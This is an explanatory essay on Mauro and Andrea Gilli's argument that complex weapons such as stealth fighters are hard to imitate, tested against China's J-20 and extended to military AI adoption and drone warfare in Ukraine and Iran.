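# Mauro Gilli on Whether Military AI Is Hard to Imitate

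## Why advanced weapons became hard to copy: the argument up to 2019

Mauro Gilli is an Italian political scientist who studies military technology. He has been Professor of Military Strategy and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin since 2025, after nine years at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zurich. He has written most of his research on weapons with his identical twin brother Andrea, who worked at the NATO Defense College in Rome in 2019. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, published in the winter 2018/19 issue of *International Security*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argued that modern weapons have become so complex that a rival can no longer catch up quickly or cheaply by imitation. By imitation they mean reproducing a foreign weapon's performance through copying, espionage or reverse engineering (taking a weapon apart to learn how it works).

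### The advantage of backwardness

The view they oppose goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who described an "advantage of backwardness" that lets latecomers catch up cheaply by using the leaders' research. On this view, a state that copies a weapon avoids the leader's dead ends and most of the research cost, and can spend the savings on improving the design, perhaps beyond the original. Many theorists of international relations assumed this. Kenneth Waltz, for example, wrote that the weapons of the major powers come to look much the same everywhere, which would mean that no lead in weapons lasts long.

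From the 1990s, other scholars gave more reasons to expect copying to become even easier. Globalization opened foreign suppliers and factories to latecomers. Commercial firms took over much of the research behind electronics and software, so many "dual-use" parts, which have both civilian and military uses, went on open sale. Hackers could steal design files in bulk, and Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, feared "the greatest transfer of wealth in history".

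The brothers ask why, if copying is so easy, any state pays to invent weapons. They argue that a copier gains an advantage only if it can build up the necessary industry without great delay and get the leader's know-how before the weapon is obsolete. Both conditions held for an industrialized great power around 1900, but the brothers think rising complexity has since undermined them.

### How complexity works against the copier

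Complexity covers the number of parts in a system, how strongly they affect one another, and how precisely each must work. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35, according to Gilli and Gilli. The F-22 and F-35 are American stealth fighters, whose shape and coating return very little radar energy. Software controls everything on board such jets, from the radar to the pilot's oxygen.

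An illustrative calculation, which is not the Gillis' own, shows why the number of parts matters. Suppose a machine works only if every part works, and each part works independently with probability 0.999. A machine with 1,000 parts then works about 37% of the time (0.999^1000), and one with 10,000 parts works about once in 22,000 tries. For a machine with 300,000 parts to work 90% of the time, each part could fail no more than about once in 2.8 million tries. Real aircraft carry backups for vital parts, which eases the problem. But the calculation also ignores the ways parts disturb one another, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, from about 500,000 pairs among 1,000 parts to 45 billion among 300,000.

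Systems integration means making all these components, software and networks work together reliably. Mauro Gilli stressed its importance in a March 2019 interview he and his brother gave to Franz-Stefan Gady of the magazine *The Diplomat*. His example was a sound component that corrodes more easily than it should because of the electrochemical potential between it and the part next to it. Someone who copied both parts accurately from stolen drawings but used a slightly different alloy could have this problem.

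Faults this small can ruin a weapon's performance. In a turbofan, the jet engine used in modern fighters, a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface are enough to spoil the low radar signature. A nearly correct copy may therefore have little military value, and the final improvements are also the most expensive. By one estimate that the brothers cite, the last 10% of most projects takes 40% of the total cost.

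Much of the skill needed for that last stretch is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Designers choose materials, layouts and production methods by judgement, then test, tinker and change their minds. Years later, they may be unable to explain why they settled on a particular detail. The article's best evidence comes from the United States, which failed repeatedly when it tried to make more of a material code-named Fogbank that it needed to refurbish nuclear warheads. Few records of the 1980s process survived, and nearly all the experienced staff had left. The US took ten years and spent more than $90 million to reproduce its own material.

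Such knowledge is also spread across many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. An engineer who defects today brings only a fraction of the knowledge a rival needs. Andrea Gilli told Gady that kidnapping one key engineer to obtain a weapon, as happens in action films, would no longer work.

Even a state that obtains the secrets needs an advanced industrial base to use them. The brothers call this absorptive capacity, a term from management research. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to make them. In the First World War, civilian industry could fill such gaps. Rolls-Royce, for example, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business.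 The brothers argue that civilian industry can mostly no longer do this, because fighters and submarines now require tools, test facilities and experience that commercial firms have no reason to acquire.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

Examples like these show that the mechanism can operate, but not how much it matters overall. To assess that, Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers that each tried to match the best weapon of the day. Imperial Germany imitated British battleships, and China set out to imitate the F-22. They chose this pair because nearly everything that is supposed to make copying easy favoured China. The figures in the table are theirs.

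| | Germany, 1890–1916 | China, 1991–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 88% | 3,092% (to 2017) |
| Military spending | doubled | rose from $23 billion to $228 billion |
| Experience at the start | little over a decade of building warships | Soviet aircraft designs of the 1950s and 1960s |
| Access to the rival's know-how | limited, and often unused | very wide |
| Outcome | parity or better within three to five years | a fighter still inferior after about twenty years |

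In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a turbine-driven battleship that carried only big guns. It had the firepower of two or three older battleships and immediately made them obsolete. Germany responded badly at first. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who led the naval build-up, feared that costlier ships would lose him political support, so the navy ignored intelligence about the new design and held back research on turbines and long-range guns. Germany still caught up. By 1910–11 German firms were building modern turbines without foreign help. Six inches of armour from Krupp, the German steelmaker, protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916 the two fleets shot about equally well, with hit rates of 2.45% for the British and 2.3% for the Germans.

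China had far more foreign technology and expertise to draw on. Its hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of US stealth fighters. It also obtained the wreck of an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, hired engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies, and built Russian Su-27 fighters under licence. The resulting stealth fighter, the J-20, had serious weaknesses when it entered service in 2017. Small wings in front of the main ones enlarge its radar signature from the front. Its engines lacked the thrust for supercruise (sustained, fuel-efficient supersonic flight), and the more powerful engine planned for it exploded in a ground test in 2015. Chinese media also reported faults in its flight control software.

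Andrea Gilli told Gady that the brothers chose China because it is an "easy case" for the belief that globalization and cyber espionage help copiers. If the belief is true anywhere, it should be true there, so a failure there counts heavily against it. This reasoning is sound on access to secrets but weaker on skill, because China's aircraft industry began decades behind and a more capable copier might have done better. The brothers respond with a study that the US Air Force commissioned in 2017 on the cost of resuming F-22 production after a six-year break. It estimated $10 billion, a quarter of the total procurement cost of 194 aircraft. Some of that money would presumably have gone on tools and suppliers rather than lost know-how, but even a country with all the blueprints would have had to spend heavily.

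The brothers' evidence is better on time than on cost. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years from the start of the project to service, so China saved almost no time by coming second. On cost, the brothers cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and put China's saving at 14 to 20%, but those prices imply 16 to 30%. They are also prices per aircraft, whereas a copier would expect to save mainly on research and development. Software is perhaps the most important part of a modern fighter, but the brothers had little direct information about the J-20's radar or its data fusion (the merging of data from many sensors into one picture). They inferred weakness there from reported trouble with flight control, which is an easier problem.

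### Objections

Andrea Gilli told Gady that engineers, defence managers and officers mostly agreed with the article, and that the resistance came from political scientists. Their most common objection, Mauro Gilli said, was that a state with enough political will to get a weapon will find the money and get it. He answered that some production techniques take decades to master, however much a government wants them. China had worked on jet engines for fighters since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still blew up on the test stand and its engineers could not work out why. He thought his critics were generalizing from Imperial Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, which rose when technology was simpler. By the 1970s the Soviet approach was no longer enough to keep pace. He argued that imitation had become "way more difficult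 than it used to be", not that it had become impossible.

Robert Farley, a political scientist who writes on air and sea power, took the article seriously from the start. If the brothers were right, he wrote in The Diplomat, scholars who assume that military technology spreads smoothly among great powers would have to rethink the balance between the United States and China. But he pointed out that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. The brothers replied in April 2019, in the second part of The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology*. They were struck by how slowly stealth had spread. A Soviet physicist had published the theory of radar reflection in 1962 and American stealth aircraft had been in service since the 1980s, yet no other country had a fighter like the F-22. They added that second place may be worth comparatively little,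 because a stealth aircraft competes directly with the enemy's sensors, which keep improving, and the enemy detects a slightly worse aircraft first.

This answers only part of Farley's point. Second place may not help much in an air battle against the United States, but it would matter a lot to Japan, India or Taiwan. It is also hard to say that a country failed to catch up when it had been building 1950s designs a generation earlier and had since passed every aircraft maker except the American ones. That autumn *International Security* printed a further exchange, *Correspondence* (2019), between the brothers and two respondents, Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh.

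The argument also has a limit that Mauro Gilli acknowledged. Gady asked him why China should bother to match an aircraft carrier that costs over $13 billion when anti-ship missiles cost around a million dollars or less. Gilli called the objection valid but answered that the United States can do the same, as it did when its B-1 bomber forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defence. He added that China was itself buying carriers, fighters and attack submarines, which would be a waste if missiles were enough. The 2019 article is about such platforms, the large systems that carry sensors and weapons. Building a platform as good as a rival's is a separate problem from destroying the rival's, and we can infer little about how hard it is to destroy one from how hard it is to build.

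### Chinese stealth fighters since 2019

The most visible change since then is the number of J-20s. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) collects outside estimates of about 50 built by the end of 2019, some 195 in service by mid-2024, and a 300th airframe by autumn 2025. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, put production at around 120 a year in late 2025 and expects about 1,000 in service by 2030. Andreas Rupprecht, who has tracked Chinese military aircraft for many years, believes China had taken delivery of around 500 by mid-2026. That may be too high, since adding 120 a year to 300 would give about 400. Even 400 is more than double the 185 F-22s the US Air Force owns, though this comparison leaves out the F-35, which the United States and its allies fly in much larger numbers.

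Chinese engines, Mauro Gilli's chosen example, have also improved, and they have replaced Russian ones on new J-20s. The more powerful WS-15, which was meant to give the aircraft its full performance, has taken longer. Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of an upgraded J-20A flying with exhausts that match the WS-15. The aircraft wore the yellow primer typical of production or acceptance flights. TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* had already judged that the engine problem was well on the way to being solved. On 4 December 2026, J-20As flew in rehearsals for the Zhuhai air show (Newdick, *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, 2026). At the same show in 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed had gone back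 to Russian engines, which the Gillis took as a sign that the Chinese ones were unreliable.

The quality of the aircraft is harder to judge. A commentator on Chinese state television said that domestic engines let the J-20 cruise at supersonic speed. Li (2026) relayed the claim in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A*, which the state-owned *Global Times* ran under a line about China's move "from follower to leader". American assessments are less favourable. Major Derek Ecklebe of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute wrote in June 2026 that unreliable engines still limit how often the J-20 can fly. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) also gives his view that the newer J-35 reproduces features of the F-35 but puts hardware performance ahead of adaptable software and updated tactics. Both sides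 have an interest in what they say. Still, Ecklebe's criticism about software is close to what the brothers would have predicted. They would have been less likely to predict his praise for Chinese air defence, which he considers formidable because China has joined its radars, passive detectors and satellites into a single network. That is systems integration on a large scale.

The 2019 judgement has held up better as an explanation than as a forecast. The J-20 first appeared in late 2010, and even with fifty terabytes of American data, China took another fifteen years to fly a production-type aircraft with what looks like the intended engine. But in 2019 the brothers quoted experts who rated the near-term prospects of narrowing the engine gap as poor, and Andrea Gilli told Gady that the US defence industry would not lose its established advantage "anytime soon". Seven years later that advantage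 is much smaller. One reason can be inferred from the theory, although the brothers did not state it in 2019. If advanced weapons are hard to build because they require experience, a country that has spent twenty-five years acquiring it should find the next aircraft easier. China has been flying two new designs, which analysts class as sixth generation, since late 2024.

Gilli and Gilli wrote that China was not destined to fail, but that it could not catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost and time. The time China took to develop the J-20 supports the claim about time. Nobody outside China can check the claim about cost, because Beijing does not publish what it has spent on the programme.

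## Extending the argument to artificial intelligence, 2019–2020

The article on China is about aircraft and ships, which a rival has to manufacture. AI is mostly software, and anyone who has a trained model can copy it perfectly in minutes. The brothers' argument therefore applies to AI only if a military that has a model must still do a lot of difficult work before it can use it in war.

### Two ways military AI could spread

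Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and one of the brothers' two respondents in the 2019 correspondence, had set out the alternatives before the brothers' article appeared. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses besides weapons. He applied his theory of adoption capacity, which holds that a military innovation spreads faster the less it costs and the less an armed force must reorganize to use it. Innovations with civilian uses also spread faster, because firms in many countries have a reason to copy them. In his example, commercial demand for fast shipping produced dense railway networks around the world in the nineteenth century, so countries found it hard to keep a lasting advantage in railways.

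In one of Horowitz's scenarios, commercial firms continue to lead AI research and armed forces can use much the same algorithms. Firms imitate each other for profit, and some give their tools away, as Google did with its TensorFlow machine-learning software in 2015. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, but running a finished one takes far less. Other states would therefore soon catch up with any state that got ahead. With quality similar everywhere, armed forces might compete on numbers instead, and Horowitz compared the result to the many-sided rivalry over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century.

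In the other scenario, the most important military uses have no close civilian equivalent. Few businesses need anything like software that coordinates a battle at machine speed. Image recognition has civilian versions, but military versions may have to withstand jamming, hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals). Few states could copy such systems quickly. The United States, China and Russia would compete among themselves while most others fell behind, and high computing costs would widen the gap.

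Horowitz thought it was too early to choose between the two. But he regarded stealth as an outlier, "uniquely difficult to copy" by the standards of the past few centuries, and suggested that even AI built for military use might be easier to imitate. The brothers' modern case is a stealth fighter, the J-20, so if Horowitz is right, their case is a poor guide to how fast military AI will spread.

### What the brothers wrote about AI

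Andrea Gilli took up the subject first, writing alone, in *Preparing for “NATO-mation”* (Gilli, 2019), a brief that the NATO Defense College published in March. The brief listed the dangers that analysts saw in AI. One was the rapid diffusion of military capabilities, meaning the spread of weapons technology and the ability to use it. Gilli called such concerns understandable, since technological change had sometimes had similar effects. He added that people seem to have an innate fear of machines that revolt.

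On 30 August 2019 the brothers presented the paper "Military Power in the Second Machine Age" at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had created the year before to speed up its use of AI. They later cited it as a summary of the debate over whether new technologies will erode NATO's lead. The text does not appear to be public, so what they told the Pentagon about AI is unknown.

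In December 2019, Gilli and Gilli argued in *Imitation, innovation, disruption* that complexity has made it more demanding to imitate weapons, invent next-generation ones, and disrupt existing ones with new technology. They were responding to a common belief that AI, quantum computing and 3D printing offer "cheaper and less technologically demanding options" to countries without NATO's decades of experience in making weapons. On this view, a country that cannot copy the F-22 can instead use new technology to make it less useful. The brothers thought NATO's adversaries faced worse difficulties than NATO did.

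The brothers added that all this holds "especially for naval and aerial platforms intended to operate in competitive environments". That qualification matters a lot for AI, because it fits an autonomous aircraft that has to survive enemy air defences much better than it fits a program that an intelligence analyst runs on a laptop. The brothers still took AI seriously, and advised NATO to start experimenting with new technologies so that it could integrate them into its forces later.

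The longest of these works is *NATO-Mation* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2020), a study of how NATO could lead in AI. Andrea Gilli was the main author, with Mauro Gilli, Ann-Sophie Leonard and Zoe Stanley-Lockman as co-authors, so it is not evidence of what Mauro Gilli thinks on any single point. In the foreword, General André Lanata, then the NATO commander responsible for modernizing its forces, wrote that the commercial sector drives AI and would keep making it available. He therefore saw the contest as one over who could use the technology before it became obsolete. His view is close to Horowitz's scenario of fast diffusion and differs from a theory in which the technology itself is hard to obtain.

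### From a downloaded model to a working weapon

Software that recognizes targets in drone video is a good test because the civilian version is widely available. The US military began Project Maven to automate the analysis of its drone video, and Horowitz pointed out that the underlying task is the same as tagging holiday photographs. Suppose an army downloads a model that already recognizes vehicles in photographs and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The army has skipped most of the research at almost no cost, which is the expected advantage of backwardness. It still has to connect the model to its drones and guns, find data that resemble the battlefield, and change how its people work. The brothers have written or spoken about each of these tasks, though seldom with AI as the subject, and the drone example is not theirs.

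#### Integration into weapons and networks

The army first needs to get video to the model. It can put a processor on the drone, which adds weight and drains the battery, or send the video to the ground over a radio link that the enemy will try to jam. It then has to turn a box on a screen into a position on a map, using the drone's location and the angle of its camera, and pass that position to an artillery unit in a format the unit's computers accept. Small mismatches matter in software just as the corroding component does in Mauro Gilli's hardware example. If the clocks of the camera and the navigation unit are half a second apart, a drone flying at 40 metres a second will report a position 20 metres off, even though the model, camera and navigation unit all work properly.

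Gilli discussed the related subject of drones in his interview with Gady, although neither brother mentioned AI there. He said that using drones in military operations requires a communications architecture and other support that most countries lack. He also raised the possibility of pairing the F-35 with unmanned aircraft that fly ahead as sensors. If that worked, he thought, China and Russia would have to follow the United States in building more complex systems, but without its experience in advanced sensors and data fusion.

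Andrea Gilli's answer about 3D printing in the same interview also applies well to AI models. He said a 3D printer might make some components easier to copy, but it does not produce a whole engine or radar. A copied component may also cause trouble in an aircraft it was not designed for. One can infer, though he did not say so, that a downloaded model is likewise one component. The comparison is weak in one respect, because he thought printers could make only the easier parts, while the model is arguably the hardest part of a target-recognition system.

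The brothers' later work is about integration on a much larger scale. Gilli, Gilli and Grgic (2025), in *NATO, multi-domain operations and the future of the Atlantic alliance*, examined what NATO needs for operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. They warned that such operations could strain individual member countries and the alliance itself, and that the technologies that make them possible bring growing risks. In the drone example, one ally might fly the drone while a second runs the model and a third fires the gun, each with its own radios, data formats and secrecy rules.

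In a second paper that year, *Appraising the State of Play of C4ISR Infrastructure within NATO*, the brothers examined the alliance's command, communications and surveillance networks (C4ISR) and reported that incompatible systems delay 25% of data exchanges. They also wrote that Russian electronic warfare in Ukraine had shown how vulnerable NATO is to disruption of GPS and the radio links that carry tactical data. Dominika Kunertova has since made a similar case about AI for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, arguing that NATO's edge will depend on integrating AI across its digital networks and that winning with algorithms requires control of the electromagnetic spectrum.

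All of this supports the claim that integration is hard, but it gives less support to the claim that the difficulty protects the leader, since NATO is the side struggling here. The brothers note that NATO cannot currently match, at scale, Ukraine's quick adoption of commercial services such as Starlink satellite internet. A single country that buys commercial equipment in a hurry has fewer old systems to connect than an alliance of 32 members.

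#### Suitable military data

The ordinary photographs used to train a model are mostly clear daylight pictures taken from the ground. A military drone films from above, often with a thermal camera, and its targets are hidden under nets and trees. The army therefore needs thousands of labelled images of enemy equipment in the right terrain and weather. It must collect them without the enemy's cooperation, and the enemy will change its camouflage or build decoys once it works out how the software identifies targets.

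A nearly correct model, like a nearly correct aircraft, may be of little use. If a model flags 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, and one object in 1,000 is a tank, then among 100,000 objects it will find 95 of the 100 tanks and raise 999 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms will be correct. If an unfamiliar landscape raises the false-alarm rate to 3%, about 3% will be correct. To make nine alarms in ten correct, the army would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the original rate.

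The brothers have said less about data than about integration. In the C4ISR paper, they called for officers who understand data better and for shared data protocols among the allies, partly to avoid delays they attribute to the European Union's data protection law. These proposals would help allies exchange the data they have but would not supply missing data, such as pictures of camouflaged tanks. In its revised AI strategy, NATO comes closer to addressing this difficulty when it lists the technical and governance issues that arise when armed forces adopt products made for the civilian market. It also warns that good public data for training models may be running out.

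The 2019 argument applies only partly to data. Like tacit knowledge, good military data come from long experience, and a newcomer cannot gather them quickly. But unlike tacit knowledge, a labelled set of images can be copied as a file. Stolen training data from Project Maven would be more immediately useful than most blueprints, at least until the targets changed their appearance or the thief's cameras proved too different. The brothers' argument that espionage does little to help imitators is therefore weaker for data than for jet engines.

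#### Organizational change

Once the model works, the unit using it must decide who checks an alarm, who may order fire based on it, and what happens when an experienced sergeant disagrees with the software's output. Somebody also has to collect the errors and send them to engineers who can retrain the model. This requires a contract that allows a new version every few weeks, whereas armed forces usually buy equipment on a schedule of years.

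Andrea Gilli told Gady that how a technology is used in war matters more than the technology itself. He also expected that as information became more plentiful, analysis would become more important and people more central. *NATO-Mation*, a study by Gilli and colleagues, went further into questions of organization. In his foreword, Lanata quoted its view that innovators need to be "protected and nurtured", and he compared its "3S" strategy to his own command's motto of starting small, thinking big and scaling up.

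By 2025 the Gilli brothers' advice was more specific. They wanted NATO to decentralize its command structures, change how it buys software, and reach 50% AI integration in command structures by 2030, though it is hard to see how anyone would measure that integration. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Securing the Digital Backbone* (2025) placed their paper in a series on the technological, institutional and organizational barriers to connected forces in Europe. The centre paid for the research with money from Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and AI to governments and stands to gain if they follow such advice.

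Horowitz offers the better historical evidence on organizations, and in much of it the leading power adapts less well than its rivals. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so attached to the battleship that it wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for the big guns. The United States and Japan, which had invested less in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. In 1940 both Germany and its opponents had tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had worked out a better way of combining them. Horowitz concluded that the leading military power, which in 2018 was the United States, usually runs the greatest risk of failing to adapt.

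Gilli considered drone video an easy case because software that sorts footage threatens no prestigious job. Project Maven therefore met little resistance. He expected much more if swarms of cheap drones began to replace piloted aircraft, and he saw a sign of such resistance in the US Navy's decision to fund the MQ-25, a drone that refuels piloted aircraft, instead of an armed stealthy drone based on its experimental X-47B.

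The main difficulty in extending the 2019 argument to AI is that experience may not favor the leader. Experience helps a country build fighters, and the leader has the most of it, but experience with old methods can be a handicap in reorganizing an armed force. The organizational barrier is real, but it could hold back the United States more than a rival with less to give up.

### Lindsay and the conditions that war lacks

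Jon Lindsay, who teaches international relations and cybersecurity at the Georgia Institute of Technology, raised similar doubts for different reasons. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) noted that nearly all the impressive uses of AI had come from the commercial world. In business, AI has plentiful data and many opportunities for training, and AI companies work under laws that make other people's behaviour fairly predictable. War is rare, confusing and lawless, so commercial success may be a poor guide to performance in combat.

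A shop that uses cameras to identify products films the same undisguised goods every day, and a customer who is charged for the wrong item will complain. An artillery unit firing at a tank identified by a drone may never learn whether it destroyed a real tank or a wooden decoy, so the errors most useful for training the model are the least likely to be reported.

Lindsay also objected to thinking of AI as a simple substitute for soldiers. Cars replaced horses only because people also built roads, repair shops and petrol stations, and he expected military AI to need as much supporting change. His historical example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s to build an automated shield against ballistic missiles, where the conditions that automation required proved frustrating to create. He predicted that armed forces would use AI mainly in orderly settings,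 and that they would add procedures to make their work orderly enough. One drawback, he thought, could be administration too complex for anyone to manage.

In *The More Dismal Science*, a response paper for an economics conference, Lindsay (2024) criticized the assumption that better data, chips and algorithms simply add up to more military power. He argued that AI makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of the data and human judgement that prediction needs to be useful. As a result, armed forces become more complex and harder to coordinate in combat. Andrea Gilli had made a similar point in 2019, when he expected people to become more central as information grew.

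Lindsay and the Gillis agree that an AI model is far from being a military capability, but they disagree about which side the remaining obstacles hurt. The Gillis argue that latecomers lack the leader's industrial experience, which preserves the leader's advantage. Lindsay argues that the obstacles come from war itself and affect both sides. If useful battlefield data are scarce for everyone, American experience with stealth aircraft does little to help, and the advantage may go to whichever army has fought most recently.

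Lindsay's own argument has a similar weakness. He wrote that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be", partly because wars are too rare to train AI on. That is true of short wars with long gaps between them, but much less so of a war that lasts years, in which drones film the same kinds of targets every day.

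## Whether drones and AI help weaker forces: the record of recent wars

Ukraine has been fighting Russia's invasion since February 2022, and in 2026 the United States and Israel fought Iran for 39 days. In both wars the weaker country relied heavily on cheap drones, so these wars are the best test so far of the levelling claim, the view that cheap, widely available AI and drones shrink the advantage of the strongest armed forces. Mauro Gilli has doubted that view since 2016, nearly always in work with his brother and others.

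People in this debate often conflate three questions: whether a weaker side can obtain the technology, whether it can inflict serious losses with it, and whether it can match a great power's whole force. The answers can differ, since a country may sink a rival's ships with drones and still be unable to sail its own.

### The levelling claim

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in "Losing the War of the Future" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the United States has no clear lead in the technologies now changing war and will not gain one. It once led in stealth and precision weapons, but small drones come from a hobby market that the Chinese company DJI dominates, and AI comes from commercial firms whose advances soon spread abroad.

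Scharre's main evidence is the war with Iran. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes between 28 February and 8 April 2026. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, killed seven American service members, and destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft. One was a $300 million E-3 Sentry, a flying radar station, and the United States has only 15 of them left. When Scharre wrote in June, the Iranian government was still in power and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

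The costs also favoured Iran. Scharre puts the price of a Shahed, Iran's best-known one-way attack drone, at $35,000 and that of a Patriot interceptor at $4 million. If all 4,400 drones had been Shaheds, they would have cost about $154 million, roughly half the price of one E-3. Shooting each one down with a single Patriot would have cost $17.6 billion. The United States has cheaper interceptors, but according to Scharre it still used up about half of its Patriots and 50 to 80% of its THAAD missiles, which it needs against ballistic missiles.

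Michael Horowitz, who set out two scenarios for military AI in 2018, uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. Guidance used to be expensive, so armed forces had to choose between many inaccurate shells and a few guided missiles. Commercial cameras, processors and satellite navigation have made guidance cheap, so a country with a small defence budget can now afford many accurate weapons. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he said that war is increasingly different but not everything has changed, and that he does not love the word "revolutionary".

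Scharre's argument about AI is mostly a forecast. He expects every armed force and armed group to get tools like those the US military used against Iran, where AI helped to prioritize targets and plan strikes. In his example from that war, however, the stronger side was the one using AI. He also thinks that being the first military to adopt a tool matters most, and he is pessimistic about the Pentagon's ability to do so. Its Replicator programme of 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems and produced only hundreds.

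### Gilli's drone studies

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), the Gilli brothers asked whether drones would spread as easily as many scholars assumed. They argued that making advanced drones takes facilities and experience that other industries cannot supply, and that using them takes organization and infrastructure. They examined surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target. They found that even the United States, Britain, France and Germany had struggled to build or adopt such systems.

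Gilli and Gilli (2016) reported in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* that a single large drone requires 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, whether it is a Reaper, the main American armed drone, or a Global Hawk, a surveillance drone. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Global Hawk flew 3% of surveillance missions and helped to track and destroy 40% of Iraqi tanks. It could do so only because satellites carried its pictures, control centres processed them and jets attacked the targets. Gilli and Gilli (2018) added in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* that such a network performs only as well as its weakest node.

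In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested the common beliefs that drones favour the attacker, level differences in power, and make close combat unnecessary. They proposed instead that air war is a "hider-finder" competition. Since the 1960s, radars and missiles have been so deadly that each side must find the other's equipment while hiding its own, which rewards skill and good supporting equipment. They compared each theory's predictions with events in western Libya in 2019–20, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh.

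In Nagorno-Karabakh, drones helped the stronger side. Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2 drones to destroy Armenian air defences and then attack troops and tanks, which made the war look like the best case for a drone revolution. But Turkey also sent Azerbaijan electronic warfare units and skilled personnel. Armenia did not turn to drones to make up for its weakness, and fired ballistic missiles as a last resort. At Shusha, the most important battle, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines, then fought in the streets without drone support because of fog.

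In the other article of that year, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) used radar engineering to assess whether drones can beat modern air defences. They examined the three features that supposedly protect drones: small size, low altitude and slow speed. They found that small size helps little because, under the standard radar equation, detection range varies with the fourth root of the energy an object reflects. A drone that reflects a tenth as much energy as a fighter is detected at a range about 44% shorter, rather than 90%.

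Low flight helps more, because the curve of the earth hides the drone, but the defender can raise the radar. By the usual approximation, a radar on a 10-metre mast has a line of sight of about 54 kilometres to a drone flying at 100 metres. For a radar aircraft at 9,000 metres, the distance is about 430 kilometres. Flying slowly can also help a drone avoid detection, because radars normally filter out slow objects, but operators can change the filter.

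The early months of the war in Ukraine fitted these findings. Russia shot down eight or nine of the roughly 20 TB2s that Ukraine was thought to have. In *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) quote a Ukrainian pilot who recalls that the TB2s were very useful in the first days but "almost useless" once Russia had set up its air defences. They also respond to the argument that cheap drones are expendable. Equipment that helps a drone survive also raises its price, they write, and AI improves air defences as well as drones.

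Both studies of 2022, however, concentrated on drones weighing more than 600 kilograms. The radar article left out the smallest drones because their short range and light payload limit their effect, "at most, to the tactical level". A Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms and most drones at the Ukrainian front weigh far less, so the weapons that have mattered most since 2022 fall outside the studies' main analysis. In *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare*, Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues (2023) called drones an evolution rather than a revolution, but they limited this claim to large drones.

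### Obtaining drones and battlefield AI

The brothers made their clearest forecasts in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016). They pointed out that Turkey had failed to build its own version of the Predator, a 20-year-old American design, and that Iran had a long history of showing off fake weapons. They expected only the richest and most advanced countries to field drones good enough to affect the global distribution of military power. In 2020 Turkish drones destroyed Armenian air defences, and in 2026 Iran launched 4,400 drones in under six weeks.

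Ukraine shows how quickly a country can start producing drones. It made fewer than 500 in 2022 and four million in 2025, and aims to make eight million in 2026, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters flown by pilots wearing goggles that show the camera's view. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* said they cost about $200 to $1,000 and fly 5 to 15 kilometres. They need no satellite link or control centre, so most of the obstacles the Gilli brothers listed in 2016 do not apply.

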